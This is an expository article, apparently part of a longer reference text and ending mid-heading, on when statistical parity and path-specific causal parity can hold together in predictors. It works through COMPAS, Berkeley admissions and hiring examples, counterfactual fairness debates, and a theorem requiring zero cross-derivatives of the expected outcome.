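# When statistical parity and path-specific parity can be satisfied together in linear and non-linear models

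## What do statistical parity and parity along causal paths each require?

In algorithmic fairness, statistical parity and path-specific parity are conditions meant to keep predictions from discriminating by a feature such as race, sex or age. Statistical parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group defined by that feature. Path-specific parity requires removing the feature's influence on the prediction along some causal paths and keeping it along others. A single predictor can usually both remove and keep influence as required when the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes, but often cannot when the causes multiply one another.

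For example, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use age, race and the number of prior offences to score the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The score is modelled on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used. Its designers want age and race to have no direct influence on the score. They accept prior offences as a proper basis for prediction, knowing that the number differs by age and race. Race may therefore affect the score only through prior offences.

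Here, age and race are the protected attributes, the features whose influence on predictions somebody wants to restrict. A protected attribute is usually written X. The outcome Y is whether the person reoffends, and the predictor Ŷ is the rule that turns the recorded features into a score.

### Paths, mediators and spurious effects

To speak of routes at all, one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, saying how each variable comes about from its direct causes and from background noise. With A for age, R for race and W for the number of prior offences, the part of the model that matters is

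W = f_W(A, R, U_W)

Y = f_Y(A, R, W, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything outside the model, such as where a person grew up or how hard the local police were working that year. The equations are one-way assignments, so changing a person's record changes the risk, but not the reverse. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

The predictor adds one more equation, Ŷ = f_Ŷ(A, R, W). *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) treats Ŷ as a variable with inputs but no effects. The designer can normally choose only f_Ŷ, because f_W and f_Y describe processes that already exist in the world, including their biases.

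In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and a causal path is a chain of arrows that all point forward. Race (R) has two causal paths to the outcome (Y), R → Y and R → W → Y. The number of prior offences (W) is a mediator on the longer path because race influences it, perhaps through biased policing, and it influences the outcome.

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome (or in the score) when a change in the protected attribute acts along one chosen path only. Defining it for race requires giving race two values at once. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrate this with a nicotine patch, which separates two ways smoking affects health by giving a person the nicotine exposure of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker. Similarly, Y(r, W(r′)) is the outcome for somebody whose race is r along the direct path, but whose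 prior offences are what they would have been under race r′. The direct effect of race is the difference between this outcome and the outcome under r′ throughout. Nabi and Shpitser find the same comparison in a 1996 US appeals court ruling, in which the court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race and all else been equal.

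The total effect is the effect of a change in X along all paths together. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) writes it as E[Y | do(x₁)] − E[Y | do(x₀)], where do(x) means that an intervention sets X to x.

A longstanding objection to path-specific parity is that nobody can intervene on race. Kilbertus and colleagues grant that such interventions are notoriously hard to conceive, and they prefer to intervene on proxies, such as a name on a form. How one answers the objection changes what path effects mean but not how they are calculated.

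Some of the association between race and the score does not come from the influence of race at all. In the COMPAS data race and age vary together. Suppose one racial group is younger on average and youth raises the score. The average scores then differ by race even if race has no influence on anything. This is a spurious effect, association that comes from shared causes. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, draw it as a two-headed arrow between race on one side and age and gender on the other, and leave open what history lies behind it. Their measure of it is

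E[Ŷ(x₁) | X = x₀] − E[Ŷ(x₁) | X = x₁]

In words: give everybody the value x₁, then compare the people who really had x₀ with the people who really had x₁. Whatever difference is left cannot be the doing of X. (The word has other uses. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) reserves "spurious" for a feature that the environment produces and that has no influence on the outcome.)

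### Business necessity

The data don't determine which causal paths to allow. Accepted paths are called business necessity, a term from US employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court let employers rely on tests only if the tests reasonably measure job performance. Under the current statute, a practice that disadvantages one sex or race more than another is unlawful unless the employer shows it to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*). How strict this standard is remains disputed. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that a rational or merely convenient practice should meet it, as Knappenberger (2026) reported for Courthouse News Service.

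American law separates disparate treatment, where the decision uses the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, match disparate treatment with the direct path. Disparate impact covers the mediated and spurious paths as well, though business necessity exempts some of them. Kilbertus and colleagues call an accepted mediator a "resolving variable".

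The best-known accepted mediator is the choice of department in graduate admissions at Berkeley. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) analyses data on 4,526 applicants, in which the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa attributes the whole difference in admission rates to the choice of department and does not count the difference as unfair.

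Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be a fair reason to reject a builder but a bad reason to reject an accountant, so the same path from gender through test result to hiring can be acceptable for one job and discriminatory for another. In two papers, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a Florida court ruling on the COMPAS data, and the court rules differently in each. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, it accepts only the differences that come from age and gender. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), it also accepts those that pass through prior offences and the degree of the charge. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) states that institutions decide which paths are admissible. The paths they accept are called allowed and the ones they reject disallowed, and this division is an input to the mathematics.

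### Three requirements

Population statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means that the prediction is statistically independent of the protected attribute:

Ŷ ⊥ X, or with two groups, P(ŷ | x₁) = P(ŷ | x₀) for every value ŷ

A weaker mean version requires only equal average predictions. Both versions can be checked without a causal model because they depend only on the joint distribution of scores and groups. This is also a problem in the recidivism case, because independence rules out every association, whether direct, mediated or spurious, including the influence through prior offences that the designers meant to keep. Edström and colleagues go further and claim that a score can satisfy population parity here only by leaving out prior offences. That is slightly too strong, because if the count were some function of age and race plus independent noise, a score could use the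 noise alone and be independent of both. Such a score would still discard the part of the count that age and race explain, which is the part in dispute.

Statistical parity along a causal path is narrower than overall statistical parity, because it requires only that the protected attribute not influence the predictor along that path. It applies to disallowed paths.

Allowed paths must satisfy predictive parity, which requires the effect along each path to be the same on the predictor as on the real outcome. Earlier work on path-specific fairness required effects along disallowed paths to be zero but let effects along allowed paths take any value. Plečko and Bareinboim added the matching condition in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. Without it, a designer could allow the path through prior offences and then use a score that ignores those offences or gives them double weight.

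The name is slightly confusing because ordinary predictive parity is a different condition, Y ⊥ X | Ŷ, which means that group membership provides no further information about the outcome once the score is known. That condition does not refer to any individual causal path.

A small hiring model from *Mind the Gap* shows how these requirements differ. Gender influences whether an applicant has a doctorate, and both gender and the doctorate influence hiring. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of women and 70% of men hold a doctorate, and that the chance of being hired is 10%, plus 50 percentage points for a doctorate and 5 for being a man. Women are then hired 35% of the time and men 50%. Gender directly accounts for 5 points of this 15-point gap, and the other 10 come through the doctorate (a 20-point difference in doctorate rates × 0.50). The mean version of population parity requires men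 and women to have the same average score. If the path through the doctorate is allowed and the direct path is not, predictive parity along the allowed path requires a 10-point gap. A score that uses neither gender nor the doctorate closes the gap and therefore fails predictive parity along that path.

Either path condition is trivial to meet by itself. A constant score is not influenced along any path, and the best unrestricted forecast, the conditional mean of Y given all its direct causes, reproduces the influence on Y along every path. It is difficult to meet both conditions at once, because the score must block influence along some paths and reproduce it along others.

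All of this concerns scores, and parity in a score can disappear when a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a company that has hired 49% of female and 51% of male applicants. It fits an accurate score and hires everyone who scores at least one half, so it now hires every man and no woman. The paper therefore distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Under the weak version, the score may carry the real effect along an allowed path but thresholding may not add to it, while the strong version puts no constraint on thresholding.

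### Contrasts and derivatives

For a categorical attribute such as race, the path conditions compare two values. Write Ŷ(π(x)) for the prediction when X takes the value x along the path π only. Statistical parity along a disallowed path is then

E[Ŷ(π(x₁))] − E[Ŷ(π(x₀))] = 0

and predictive parity along an allowed path is

E[Ŷ(π(x₁))] − E[Ŷ(π(x₀))] = E[Y(π(x₁))] − E[Y(π(x₀))]

where the averages run over some fixed set of people, for instance everybody whose actual value is x₀. These differences are called contrasts. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) uses the same form for a whole bundle of unfair paths at once: set the attribute to 1 along the bundle and to 0 elsewhere, and subtract the result of setting it to 0 everywhere.

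Age is awkward for contrasts. One would have to compare 20 with 21, 20 with 45, 33 with 60 and so on, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ages. Edström and colleagues replace the comparisons with slopes. By the chain rule, a small change in age passes along a path as the product of the slopes of its links, so statistical parity along A → W → Ŷ becomes

(∂f_W/∂a) · (∂f_Ŷ/∂w) = 0

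for every age and every value of the background noise. A longer path has more factors and a direct path has only one, ∂f_Ŷ/∂a. A product is zero when one factor is, so it is enough to cut the path at a single link. Simply leaving the last variable out of the predictor will do it, a practice known as fairness through unawareness.

For predictive parity they require the slopes to agree link by link: each variable on the path must respond to the one before it, on average, as its real counterpart does. Usually the designer generates only Ŷ and takes all the other variables as the world delivers them. The earlier links then agree automatically and one equation remains,

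∂f_Ŷ/∂w = ∂/∂w E[Y | A = a, R = r, W = w]

at every combination of a, r and w. A predictor that has zero slope along all disallowed paths and matching slopes along all allowed ones is what Edström and colleagues call a fair predictor. Their main theorem, on when one exists, concerns this pointwise form.

The slope conditions are mostly stricter than the contrast conditions. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor with zero slope along every directed path also has zero direct and indirect contrasts for any pair of attribute values. They prove a similar implication for predictive parity when the background noises are independent. The converse fails in general because a contrast is an average over people, so a positive effect on some can cancel a negative effect on others. Neither form of the path condition constrains the spurious effect when applied to directed paths. Edström and colleagues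 recommend contrasts for attributes with only a few values.

A training penalty is a term added to the prediction error that a learning algorithm minimises, and it increases the total when a predictor breaks a requirement. Edström and colleagues use one penalty for slopes along disallowed paths and another for mismatched slopes along allowed paths. The two penalties are compatible if a single predictor can bring both to zero.

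### A model with two outcomes

One small model is enough to show most of what can happen, and Edström and colleagues also train their neural networks on data from it. Its features are

X = U + U_X

Z = U + U_Z

W = X + U_W

where U, U_X, U_Z and U_W are independent standard normal variables. X is the protected attribute. Z is another feature, correlated with X only because both contain the unobserved U. W is a mediator. The direct path X → Y is disallowed, and the links W → Y and Z → Y are allowed, which makes X → W → Y an allowed path. The model comes with two alternative outcomes, one linear and one a product:

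Y = −X + Z + W + U_Y

Y = X·Z·W + U_Y

The noise U_Y is independent of the rest, and its variance σ² can be set at will.

In the equations, X and Z are each the sum of two independent variables with variance 1, so each has variance 2. W is X plus another independent variable with variance 1, so its variance is 3. X and Z share only U, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1. W and Z also have covariance 1, because the variable added to X is independent of Z.

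| Covariance | X | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The diagonal holds the variances. The two path conditions fix what slope the predictor must have in each input:

| Slope of Ŷ in | Linear outcome | Product outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X (disallowed) | 0 | 0 |
| Z (allowed) | 1 | X·W |
| W (allowed) | 1 | X·Z |

With the product outcome, the slopes that the predictor must copy contain X, the variable it must not respond to.

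For the linear outcome, a unit increase in X has a direct effect of −1 on Y and an effect of +1 through W, so the total effect of X on Y is zero. X and Y are still correlated, with a covariance of −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. All of this covariance is spurious and comes from the U that X shares with Z.

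## Does equality between groups imply zero influence along each path, or the reverse?

Neither implies the other. A predictor can give all groups the same distribution of scores even though the protected attribute affects every person's score. One group can also score higher on average when the attribute has no influence on the predictor. Both possibilities follow from a formula that divides the gap between two groups among direct, indirect and spurious paths.

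### Dividing the gap

In 2018 Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, published this formula as the causal explanation formula. To derive it, take two groups, x₀ and x₁, and write down four average scores:

E[Ŷ | X = x₀]

E[Ŷ(x₁, W(x₀)) | X = x₀]

E[Ŷ(x₁) | X = x₀]

E[Ŷ | X = x₁]

The top line is the actual average of group x₀. The second line gives the same people the value x₁ along the direct path only and leaves their mediators unchanged. The third line gives them x₁ along every causal path. The bottom line is the average of the people who actually have x₁. The changes from each line to the next are the direct, indirect and spurious effects, in that order. They add up to the gap between the groups because each of the two middle averages is added once and subtracted once.

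In the hiring model with the doctorates, taking women as x₀, the four averages are 35%, 40%, 50% and 50%. The difference between the last two is zero because gender shares no causes with the other variables.

Published versions of the formula contain minus signs. Plečko and Bareinboim write the gap as the direct effect minus the indirect and spurious effects, because they measure the latter two for a change from x₁ back to x₀. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) starts from the members of group x₁ and puts the minus sign on the direct effect instead. Both versions use the probability of each score instead of the average score, so the formula covers full population parity, not only equal averages.

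There is no gap if all three effects are zero, a condition Plečko and Bareinboim call causal statistical parity. The converse fails because nonzero effects can add up to zero. The spurious effect counts toward the gap just as the other two do, although the path conditions do not constrain it.

When all the equations are linear, one can calculate the three effects from the coefficients. Zhang and Bareinboim's *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models* traces the method to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. If the variables are scaled to have variance 1, one finds the covariance of X and Y by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding the products. For unscaled variables, one also multiplies each product by the variance of the variable where the path begins, which is X for a causal path and the shared cause for a spurious one.

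Take any linear score Ŷ = aX + bW + cZ in the small model of the previous section. X has variance 2 and the shared cause U has variance 1. The path X → Ŷ therefore contributes 2a to the covariance, X → W → Ŷ contributes 2b, and X ← U → Z → Ŷ contributes c. Dividing by the variance of X gives the change in the average score per unit of X:

a + b + c/2

The terms of the sum are the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Because all the variables are jointly normal, a linear score is independent of X when this sum is zero. Causal statistical parity requires each term to be zero, and in this model only a constant score satisfies that.

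Zhang and Bareinboim show that in linear models, the terms do not depend on which value of X is the baseline. In other models they can, and if X and W interact, the direct and indirect effects also depend on which of the two changes comes first.

### Scores whose paths cancel

Three scores show what the sum can hide.

| Score | Direct | Through W | Spurious | Gap per unit of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
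| Z − W/2 | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | 1/2 |
| W − X | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The score Z − W/2 satisfies population parity. Its covariance with X is 1 − 2/2 = 0, and it has the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 7/4, at every value of X. An auditor who saw only scores and groups would find no difference between groups. But raising a person's X by one unit would raise W by one unit and lower the score by half a unit. People with a high X also tend to have a high Z, which offsets this effect, so their scores are not lower on average.

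The balance depends on the population. If the shared cause U had variance 3 instead of 1, X would have variance 4 and covariance 3 with Z, so the spurious effect would rise to 3/4 per unit. The influence through W would still be −1/2, leaving a gap of 1/4 even though the score and the way X influences W had not changed.

One should expect such a balance from an algorithm that minimises the gap between groups, because it searches for the values at which the effects cancel. Causal researchers often assume that effects don't cancel in this way. Their assumption, called faithfulness, is that every independence in the data follows from the shape of the causal diagram. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) cites a proof that, for normal and discrete variables, exceptions have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from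 a continuous distribution. The proof doesn't apply to a designer's algorithm, because the designer doesn't draw coefficients at random.

The score Z, conversely, satisfies path-specific parity but not statistical parity. X has no influence on Z along either causal path, but the average of Z still rises by half a unit for each unit of X because X and Z both contain U. The fair predictor for the linear outcome also uses Z, which is one reason its average still differs between groups.

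With W − X, the cancellation is between two causal paths. The score equals U_W, the part of the mediator that X does not explain. It is independent of X, and changing X would not alter anyone's score. But it violates statistical parity along both the direct path and the path through W, because X affects it along each.

Such scores have practical uses. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anybody else. Write C = αX + βU for the preference for red, with X for race and U for aggressiveness, and Y = γU for accidents. A regression on colour alone overcharges the group. A regression on colour and race gives

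Ŷ = (γ/β)·C − (αγ/β)·X = γU

The insurer has to use race to remove its influence, so this solution is unacceptable to anyone who disallows the direct path in itself, as the designers of the recidivism score do.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues wrote the insurance example to illustrate their own definition. A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have the same distribution had the person's protected attribute been different. With V for the other recorded features, the condition is

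P(Ŷ(x′) = y | X = x, V = v) = P(Ŷ(x) = y | X = x, V = v)

for every score y, every record (x, v) and every alternative value x′. Checking it takes three steps. From the person's record, one infers the background noise. One then replaces the attribute and recomputes everything that depends on it. Take somebody with X = 1, W = 3 and Z = 0, whose U_W must be 2. Had X been 0, W would have been 2 and Z would still have been 0. The score W − X stays at 2, while Z − W/2 moves from −1.5 to −1.

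Counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals because, as Kusner and colleagues point out, opposite effects on different people can cancel out in an average. It also combines all causal paths and ignores spurious association. For the linear scores above, it therefore requires a + b = 0, whereas population parity requires a + b + c/2 = 0. Z meets only the counterfactual condition, Z − W/2 meets only the parity condition, and W − X meets both.

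Despite this, several authors have argued that the two conditions are the same or nearly so. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that each condition implies the other. Silva (2024), who introduced the original definition of counterfactual fairness with three co-authors, rejects this claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The two implications rest on different assumptions.

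### From counterfactual fairness to parity

This direction holds if the protected attribute shares no causes with the other variables. The clearest proof is in Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. In their model, sex influences the choice of department, and both influence admission. Write X for sex and Y for the admission decision, and suppose that decisions are counterfactually fair. Averaging the condition over departments gives

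P(Y(x′) | X = x) = P(Y | X = x)

so women, for example, would have had the same admission rate had they been men. Because sex shares no causes with department or admission, women who had been men would also have had the same rate as actual men:

P(Y(x′) | X = x) = P(Y | X = x′)

The two right-hand sides must then be equal, which is population parity. In the causal explanation formula, the last equation sets the spurious effect to zero. The whole gap is then the total effect of sex, which counterfactual fairness makes zero. Bhadane and colleagues note that the proof still works if some hidden factor influences both the choice of department and admission. It would fail only if sex itself shared a cause with another variable.

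The full Berkeley records for autumn 1973 show that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 men and 34.6% of 4,321 women. Under the assumptions of the proof, these decisions cannot have been counterfactually fair. Yet the original analysis by Bickel and colleagues in 1975 found no significant difference between the sexes within departments. Under counterfactual fairness, as under population parity, influence through the choice of department counts as unfair. Anyone who considers that influence fair needs a path-specific condition, such as the one Kusner and colleagues sketch in their appendix with Berkeley as the example.

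Kusner and colleagues had already linked their definition to parity in a lemma with two conditions. The recorded features must determine any background noise the predictor uses, and any recorded features the predictor uses must be independent of the protected attribute once that noise is known. The argument around the lemma also assumes that the noise is independent of the attribute. W − X meets these conditions because it consists only of U_W, which can be computed from the record. The lemma does not cover Z, because U cannot be determined from the records and Z remains correlated with X. Silva has since conceded that the appendix confused ordinary parity with a different notion, in which the predictor is not a function of the attribute.

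Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the latent variables, the unrecorded traits a counterfactually fair predictor relies on, are independent of the protected attribute. One reason they give is that no arrow leads into the protected attribute in any causal model they know of. The other is that latent variables are supposed to represent what a person can control, which they think should not depend on race or gender. Their proof of parity is sound under this assumption, and Silva accepts it for that special case.

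The assumption excludes variables like Z, which are correlated with the attribute but are not its effects. Kusner and colleagues allow a predictor to use such variables, since any function of things the attribute does not influence is counterfactually fair. They add that one would typically expect the causes of a protected attribute to be protected too, so if race is protected, the mother's race should be as well. In the small model, this would mean protecting U. Z would then be an effect of a protected variable, so the score Z would no longer be counterfactually fair. Silva insists that this was advice about choosing protected attributes, not part of the definition. On that reading, Z is a counterexample to the claim that counterfactual fairness implies parity.

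Fawkes and colleagues proved the same implication some months before Rosenblatt and Witter but drew nearly the opposite lesson. They start from models in which all background noises are independent and the protected attribute shares no causes with any other variable. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, meaning that the features people would have under a given value of the attribute are independent of the value they actually have. In a trial, assigning treatments at random guarantees this. In data on law school applicants, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all have gone to college, taken the admission test and ended up with the same range of grades as the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues find that hard to believe, since some of those men might never have applied if they had been born female.

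Selection can thus create a spurious effect even if sex is as good as random at birth. Fawkes and colleagues prove that it does in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income. The dataset contains people from the 1994 US census who worked at least some hours and earned more than 100 dollars. Women enter it at a little under half the rate of men. If ignorability held among those selected, no woman's chance of inclusion could exceed that ratio. But a woman who meets the criteria is certain to be included, so ignorability fails, and a truly counterfactually fair score is no longer guaranteed to satisfy parity. An analyst who fits one of the usual models to these data will get a score with parity, but has no reason to think that it is counterfactually fair. The same failure undermines the path-specific effects estimated on Adult by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa, because their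 methods also need independent noise.

### From parity to counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter argue for this direction by taking any predictor that satisfies parity and declaring its output to be the person's latent variable. By parity, this variable is independent of the protected attribute. They then define a new predictor that returns the latent variable. Since this predictor does not use the attribute, changing the attribute cannot change the prediction.

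The argument shows nothing about the people concerned when applied to Z − W/2, because it relies on that number being a fixed trait, and in the small model the number falls by a half whenever X rises by one. The new predictor is counterfactually fair in a causal model invented for the purpose but not in the model that generated the data. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their theorem concerns the case where one may build the causal model oneself, and they cite an earlier result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once the model is given. Silva objects that labeling a quantity a latent variable does not give it causal meaning. That seems right, since the definition concerns what would have happened to a real person.

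Silva also gives a counterexample in which ignorability holds, so that shared causes and selection cannot be to blame. There are two groups, 0 and 1, and one recorded feature V. Each person has two potential values of it, V(0) and V(1), one for each group. They are jointly normal with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The score is the person's standing within their own group:

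Ŷ = (V − μ_X) / σ_X

It has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so statistical parity holds. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's simple benchmarks applies nearly the same procedure to the outcome labels.

If a person in group 0 with score s had instead belonged to group 1, their score would have been normally distributed with mean ρs and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, a person two standard deviations above the average of group 0 would, on average, have been one standard deviation above the average of group 1. The score is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, which means that everyone would keep the same rank if they changed groups. We cannot determine ρ from any data, because we never observe the same person in both groups. Even with a randomised experiment, we could learn only the separate distribution of scores in each group.

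Many causal models implicitly fix ρ at 1. The equation W = X + U_W in the small model does so because each person's U_W is the same whatever the value of X. Under that equation, a linear score that uses only X and W and satisfies parity must be a multiple of W − X, so it is counterfactually fair. Silva describes this as parity implying counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. If each person instead had a different noise term for each value of X, W − X would still satisfy parity, but changing a person's X could change their score.

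## When can disallowed influence be removed and allowed influence kept?

A predictor can remove disallowed influence and keep allowed influence if the allowed variable has the same effect on the expected outcome at every value of the protected attribute. Edström and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary when there are two direct links, one disallowed and one allowed.

### Two population conditions that exclude each other

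The older result says that population statistical parity (Ŷ ⊥ X) and ordinary predictive parity (Y ⊥ X | Ŷ) cannot both hold unless the outcome itself is independent of the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim, who take it from a 2017 tutorial by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, use it as their starting point. The proof averages the outcome over all scores within a group x:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, ŷ) · P(ŷ | x) = Σ P(y | ŷ) · P(ŷ) = P(y)

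where the sums run over the scores ŷ. Ordinary predictive parity removes x from the first factor, and statistical parity removes it from the second. The outcome must then have the same distribution in every group.

In the hiring model with the doctorates, the company hires 35% of women and 50% of men. No score can therefore have the same distribution for women and men and also correspond to the same chance of a job for both, because the hiring rates would then have to be equal. A constant score satisfies statistical parity, but gender still helps to predict who gets the job. The best forecast gives women 10% without a doctorate and 60% with one, and men 15% and 65%. Each score is the true hiring rate of the people who receive it, so gender adds no information beyond the score, but men score 15 points higher on average, which violates statistical parity.

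Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in general, a score equal to the true probability of the outcome given all the features satisfies ordinary predictive parity. An algorithm that learns to predict well will therefore tend towards predictive parity, even without a fairness constraint.

The condition can be related to causal influence by splitting the difference in outcomes between two groups at the same score into two terms. One is the effect of X on the outcome for people with that score. The other arises because people from different groups who reach the same score have different backgrounds. Suppose that in a linear model, belonging to group x₁ adds 5 points to both the outcome and the score. Members of x₀ with the same score must then have backgrounds worth 5 points more, which exactly offsets the effect of X on the outcome. If belonging to x₁ added only 3 points to the score, but the score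 was otherwise the best forecast, the offset would be 3 points, and members of x₁ would do 2 points better than members of x₀ at every score.

### A choice for each path

This led Plečko and Bareinboim to set the requirement separately for each path. They list the paths between X and the score and mark each with 1 if business necessity covers it and 0 if not. The score must satisfy statistical parity along paths marked 0 and predictive parity along paths marked 1. If only direct, indirect and spurious effects are distinguished, there are eight ways to mark them. An auditor computes each effect on the outcome and on the score, and rejects the score if any effect violates its requirement.

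Marking every path 0 gives causal statistical parity, which implies population parity. When every path is marked 1, the best forecast meets the requirements. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that it has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome, provided that the causal diagram leaves out no shared causes. They equate marking every path 1 with ordinary predictive parity, which is right for the best forecast but not for every score that meets the requirements. For example, adding random noise to the best forecast leaves all the average effects unchanged, so the noisy score still meets them. But a high score would then be partly due to noise, and more so in the group with the lower average, so group membership would help to predict the outcome even when the score is known.

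A score between the two ends may satisfy neither population condition. Suppose the designers of the hiring score allow the path through the doctorate but not the direct path. They can score every applicant with a doctorate at 60% and everyone else at 10%. Women then average 35% and men 45%, which violates statistical parity. Among applicants who score 60%, the company hires 60% of the women and 65% of the men, which violates ordinary predictive parity. But gender has no direct influence on the score, and a doctorate has the same effect on the score as on real hiring.

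The impossibility result therefore still holds, because a path with a real effect on the outcome can't have both no effect and its full effect on the score. Plečko and Bareinboim avoid the conflict by never requiring both on the same path. On the COMPAS data, they fitted scores for four choices of which effects to allow, all with the direct effect disallowed. The score with no effects allowed came closest to statistical parity and was farthest from ordinary predictive parity. Allowing both the indirect and spurious effects reversed this.

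Designers often want to separate more than three effects. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates AI models that screen résumés, separates mediators that measure job qualifications from mediators that act as demographic proxies. The two kinds can influence each other, so the effect through each depends on which one is changed first, and the paper averages over the two orders. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies business-necessity exceptions to generated text and notes that one cannot always compute the effect along a chosen path from the available data. When one cannot, the paper assumes that people keep their rank on a variable when its causes change. Silva's example with two groups showed how much can depend on that assumption.

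### The condition for a fair predictor

Marking paths as allowed or disallowed doesn't guarantee that a score exists that meets all the requirements at once. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that such a score exists for effects averaged over people, whatever the choice of paths. Edström and colleagues require the right slope at every combination of features, which is harder to satisfy.

Let X → Y be a disallowed link and W → Y an allowed one, and let Z stand for all the other direct causes of Y. Write the expected outcome as

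m(x, w, z) = E[Y | X = x, W = w, Z = z]

The main theorem of Edström and colleagues, their Theorem 1, states that a predictor with statistical parity along X → Y and predictive parity along W → Y exists if and only if

∂²m/∂w∂x = 0

at every combination of x, w and z. The slope ∂m/∂w is the amount that a small increase in W adds to the expected outcome, per unit of W. The second derivative measures how this amount changes with X, so the theorem requires it not to change at all. In the recidivism case, a further prior offence may raise the risk by any amount, and the tenth offence may count for less than the second. But a given offence must add the same risk at every age and for every race.

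Categorical variables need differences instead of derivatives:

m(x₁, w₁) − m(x₁, w₀) = m(x₀, w₁) − m(x₀, w₀)

The hiring model satisfies this condition because a doctorate adds 50 points for men (65 − 15) and 50 for women (60 − 10).

To prove that the condition is necessary, take a predictor f(x, w, z) that meets both requirements. Statistical parity along the direct link means that ∂f/∂x = 0 everywhere. The predictor therefore doesn't vary with x, and neither does its slope in w. Predictive parity requires

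∂f/∂w = ∂m/∂w

Since the left side doesn't vary with x, neither does the right side, so ∂²m/∂w∂x = 0. If a doctorate were worth 50 points to women and 60 to men, a score without gender as an input couldn't match both values, because it would add the same number of points for women and men.

For the other direction, suppose that the second derivative is zero everywhere. Then the expected outcome splits into two parts, neither of which contains both x and w:

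m(x, w, z) = g(w, z) + h(x, z)

Now choose a constant c, such as the average age, and put it in place of x:

f(w, z) = g(w, z) + h(c, z)

This predictor doesn't contain x, so it has statistical parity along the direct link. Its slope in w is ∂g/∂w, the same as m's, so it has predictive parity along the allowed link.

In practice, one doesn't have to find g and h, because g(w, z) + h(c, z) equals m(c, w, z). One can fit the best forecast with the protected attribute included, then enter the same value c of the attribute for everybody. In the hiring example, entering every applicant as a woman gives the score of 10% or 60%, and entering everyone as a man gives 15% or 65%. The gap between the average scores of men and women is 10 points either way. Edström and colleagues use such a predictor, with X fixed at its mean, as a baseline in their experiments.

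Fitting a new forecast without the attribute gives a different result. If half of the applicants are women, the company hires 62.9% of all applicants with a doctorate and 11.9% of those without. A score based on these rates makes a doctorate worth about 51 points instead of 50. Men hold more doctorates, so the degree's estimated effect includes part of their direct advantage. The new score has statistical parity along the direct link but lacks predictive parity along the allowed one.

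Edström and colleagues call the condition a strong assumption in practice, but it concerns only the expected outcome. X and W may both affect how widely outcomes scatter around their average without ruling out a fair predictor. The theorem covers disallowed links that run directly into the outcome, and their appendix gives a separate condition for disallowed paths through a mediator.

### Predictors with other inputs

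The theorem as worded covers any predictor, but the proof of necessity assumes a deterministic one that uses only direct causes of the outcome. The assumption of determinism matters little, because if a predictor adds random noise independent of all the features, the same argument applies to the predictor's average over the noise.

The restriction on inputs matters much more. Take the features X, Z and W of the small model, but let the outcome be

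Y = X·W + U_Y

so that Z no longer influences it. The second derivative is 1, and by the theorem no fair predictor exists. Now consider the score 2·Z·W. It doesn't use X, so it has statistical parity along the direct link. But Z and X share the cause U, and the average of Z among people with X = x is x/2. For people with given values of X and W, the average score is therefore X·W, with exactly the slope in W that predictive parity requires.

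This score is a fair predictor by the general definitions of Edström and colleagues. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses Z as a proxy for X. This opens no new causal path, since X has no influence on Z. The score's slope in W is right only on average, because for an individual it is 2Z instead of X. Designers of a fair score would hardly want this. Limiting the inputs to direct causes of the outcome excludes the score.

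### More than one allowed or disallowed variable

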